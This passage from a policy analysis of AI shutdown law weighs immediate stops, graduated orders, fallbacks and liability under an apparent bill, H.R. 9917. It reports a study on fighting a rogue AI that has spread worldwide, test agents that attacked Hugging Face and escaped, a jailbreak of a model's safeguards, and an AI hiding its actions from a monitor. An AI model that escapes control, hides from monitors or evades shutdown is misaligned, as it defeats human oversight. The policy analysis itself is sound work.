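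The remaining option is to release other software against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs, and "hunter/killer" programs that would search for the AI and delete it. These would do less damage to everything else, but nobody has built them. Restrictions that kept a hunter/killer program under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the AI.

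Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, so prevention is essential and governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. The study deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which Vermeer suggests would probably be better when officials can identify specific targets. It therefore provides no evidence that an ordinary shutdown would fail.

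It does show how harmful it could be to miss the chance for one. If a system might copy itself elsewhere, h should include the risk of being left with only these options, and that risk could outweigh any disruption at hospitals. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that gives criminals useful advice but can't spread, because it will still be on its provider's computers in 12 hours.

### The case for an immediate stop

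Requiring every shutdown to be immediate has the advantage of being simple. Officials don't have to estimate h, companies can't bargain for another day, and attackers get no warning.

Campaigners often argue for the power to stop AI without saying how quickly officials should use it. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI, says in a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu that governments must be able to shut down AIs that threaten national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes an X post by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, saying that Britain isn't truly sovereign over AI if it "can't pull the plug". Neither statement rules out a wind-down period. According to Computer Weekly, the British amendment that ControlAI backs would require ministers to give data centre operators as much notice as possible.

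Opinion polls don't settle whether the stop should be immediate or gradual either. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, 86% of American voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down, but we can't tell from this how much disruption they would accept.

An immediate-stop rule could also lead to fewer stops, because officials and providers who have no milder option may wait for stronger evidence.

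### The case for graduated orders

Lieu, the bill's main sponsor, argues that in the June export order, Commerce officials had to improvise with a trade law that defined no risk thresholds and gave them no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Lieu describes the bill's approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do".

The bill doesn't require the Secretary of Homeland Security to try milder steps, such as slowing a system down or moving customers to a backup, before ordering a shutdown. It mentions those steps only among the things the Secretary must consider when writing the advance rule, and doesn't expressly list them as actions for an emergency order. The Secretary could probably still order them in an emergency, because that list is not exhaustive.

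A bigger problem is that the Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident "has occurred", even though the advance rule might require companies to have measures ready for when there is a "credible risk" of one. Mild restrictions are most useful early, when the evidence is weak, but the bill gives officials no power to order them at that stage. Officials could still sometimes act before anyone is hurt, because the listed incidents include some that need not cause harm, such as an AI hiding its actions from a monitor.

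The bill might not cover the events that prompted it. Getting past Fable 5's safeguards with a clever prompt does not clearly fit any of the incidents the bill lists. CyberScoop notes that the bill also exempts incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The sponsors could answer that the bill defines one kind of test, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, so the exemption ended when the agents got out. Congress could remove the doubt by stating in the bill that the exemption ends when a system leaves the controlled environment.

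Some lawyers and campaigners support a graduated approach. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith reads the bill as seeking a response that depends on the specific harm and need not be a complete stop. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares control systems to brakes, which let people drive faster. The comparison especially suits graduated orders, since a driver can choose how hard to brake.

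According to NEPIC, American technology companies want a law that sets an objective and transparent framework for kill switches and protects decisions to use them from the political pressure that can affect export controls. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, also looks to Congress for clearer rules. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would decide, what they would switch off and when that would be justified. Listing milder steps would resolve only part of this, because someone would still have to choose among them.

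CyberScoop argues for dropping the bill and instead requiring companies to test their models by attacking them, strengthen their security and accept clear liability. These measures could make emergencies rarer, but officials would still need to know what to do when one happened.

### The case for stopping the danger and keeping the service

A law could instead require the provider to stop the dangerous function at once, while a fallback that the provider and its customers have already tested takes over the essential work. A hospital, for example, would lose the suspect model within minutes but still have a working patient list, supplied by an older model, simpler software or its own staff.

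Business continuity advisers recommend something similar. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a government shutdown could put a firm's operations at risk unless the firm has a second system that can switch to another model immediately. NEPIC also advises firms to back up their data elsewhere, because an AI service may hold records they need to carry on without it.

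Switching to a substitute when a system is shut down can combine the speed of an immediate stop with much of the protection of a gradual one, but it is expensive and depends on preparation that many operators have not done. Some services have no adequate substitute, and an emergency serious enough to affect every powerful model could make the substitute unavailable too.

### Five drafting choices

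Legislators who want to limit disruption have several ways to do it. Each creates costs for somebody and a possible excuse for delay.

| Drafting choice | Who pays for it | Who bears the losses when the service stops | How somebody could use it to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption as a factor to consider | Almost nobody, since it requires only analysis | Dependent operators | A provider asks for another study of the effects |
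| A ladder of orders | Providers, which have to build and test finer controls | Dependent operators, though milder orders should cost them less | A provider insists on trying every milder step first |
| A tested fallback | Dependent operators, and providers that keep an older model ready | Dependent operators, with a stronger case against any that skipped the tests | A provider says its customers' fallbacks aren't ready |
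| A maximum wind-down period | The public, which faces the danger for longer | Operators that aren't ready by the deadline | Everyone treats the maximum as the normal period |
| Notice to dependents | Providers, cloud companies and vendors, which have to keep contact lists | Dependent operators, unless the law penalises whoever failed to pass on the warning | A provider keeps the system running until it has reached everyone |

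Requiring the decision-maker to consider disruption causes the least delay when an official makes the decision and the order takes effect regardless of objections. Under H.R. 9917, asking the Secretary to reconsider does not suspend an order. The risk of delay is greater when the provider weighs the disruption, as under SB 1047, because the provider also loses revenue from stopping.

Bhargava expects some opposition to the bill because finer controls are costly to build and many existing systems lack them. The law should let officials begin with any of the graduated steps, including a full shutdown, without having to take them in order.

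A fallback requirement needs a similar safeguard. The law should say that a missing fallback never postpones a stop. Otherwise, the least prepared customers will delay the stop, and their dependence can keep a dangerous system running. Regulators can penalise unprepared operators after the AI is shut down.

A maximum wind-down period limits how much time a provider can bargain for, but it can do harm if people treat it as an entitlement. In the earlier example, using all of a 12-hour maximum would be nearly ideal if each hour of delay caused $10 million in harm. At $100 million an hour, it would raise total harm from $500 million to almost $1.3 billion. A safer rule would make an immediate stop the default and let an official grant a fixed number of hours for named uses, then withdraw them at any time.

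H.R. 9917 sets no minimum or maximum period. The company must confirm that it has carried out the order "as soon as practicable". The bill's penalties may not always prevent a company from using that phrase to justify a delay. A model that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day, more than the maximum fine of $20 million. The Secretary can impose the fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The Attorney General could also go to court, which would probably worry a company more.

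Another loophole in the bill excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late report, but it might also cover a shutdown control that failed in an emergency, when 30 days would be far too long.

Notice costs less than a fallback, and it helps even if it arrives at the moment of the stop, because staff then know to start working by hand. The law should require the provider to send notice but should not delay the stop until recipients reply. The duty should also extend down the supply chain, so that a cloud company has to warn its vendors and each vendor has to warn its hospitals. Under the British amendment, notice goes to data centre operators, who may not know which hospitals depend on the machines they house.

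### Who is liable when the service stops

None of these choices determines who compensates a firm or patient harmed by a shutdown. At present, often nobody does, because contracts usually let a provider suspend an unlawful service without liability. Anthropic's standard terms, which NEPIC quotes, also allow suspension if a change in the law would make the service materially more expensive to provide, and they rule out claims for lost data and profits.

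NEPIC advises businesses to ask their suppliers for compensation if a service stops, and to limit what they owe their own customers. This is sensible for an individual firm, but if everyone does it, the loss passes along the chain to whoever has the least bargaining power, such as a small clinic that bought a standard product.

A patient has no contract with the AI provider and might sue the hospital for negligence. Bhargava explains that even when a running AI system causes harm, a claimant has to show direct causation, which is complicated when a vendor's model and a customer's data both played a part. After a shutdown, a court might also have to decide whether the hospital should have had a fallback. It has become harder for hospitals to argue that they didn't need one. NEPIC says the June suspension made kill switches a foreseeable risk, and that British organisations with a legal duty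 to be resilient could face penalties if their plans ignore that risk.

Insurance may cover part of the loss. Some policies pay for business interruption when computer systems fail without a cyberattack, but a firm would need to check whether its policy covers a government-ordered shutdown.

H.R. 9917 does not mention compensation or liability for disruption. Lieu compares the bill to American regulators' existing powers to recall dangerous food, toys and cars. However, a car maker generally has to repair a recalled car for free, and most owners can keep driving until it does. Under the bill, an AI provider would not have to provide a substitute for the system it switched off.

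Making providers pay for all the disruption would give them a strong reason to find out who depends on them, but also a reason to hesitate before voluntarily stopping a dangerous model. A better rule would protect a provider from claims over the decision to stop, but hold it liable for failing to maintain the fallback or contact list required by law.

The government could also compensate operators that depend on the system, at least when a shutdown order turned out to be mistaken. Officials would then have to take disruption seriously, though some might wait too long to order a shutdown because they feared the expense. Compensating every loss would reward hospitals that had saved money by not preparing. As a compromise, the government could cover only the losses that a tested fallback could not have prevented, and fund the payments through a levy on providers, so that the companies that profit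 from dependence on AI bear some of the cost of ending it.
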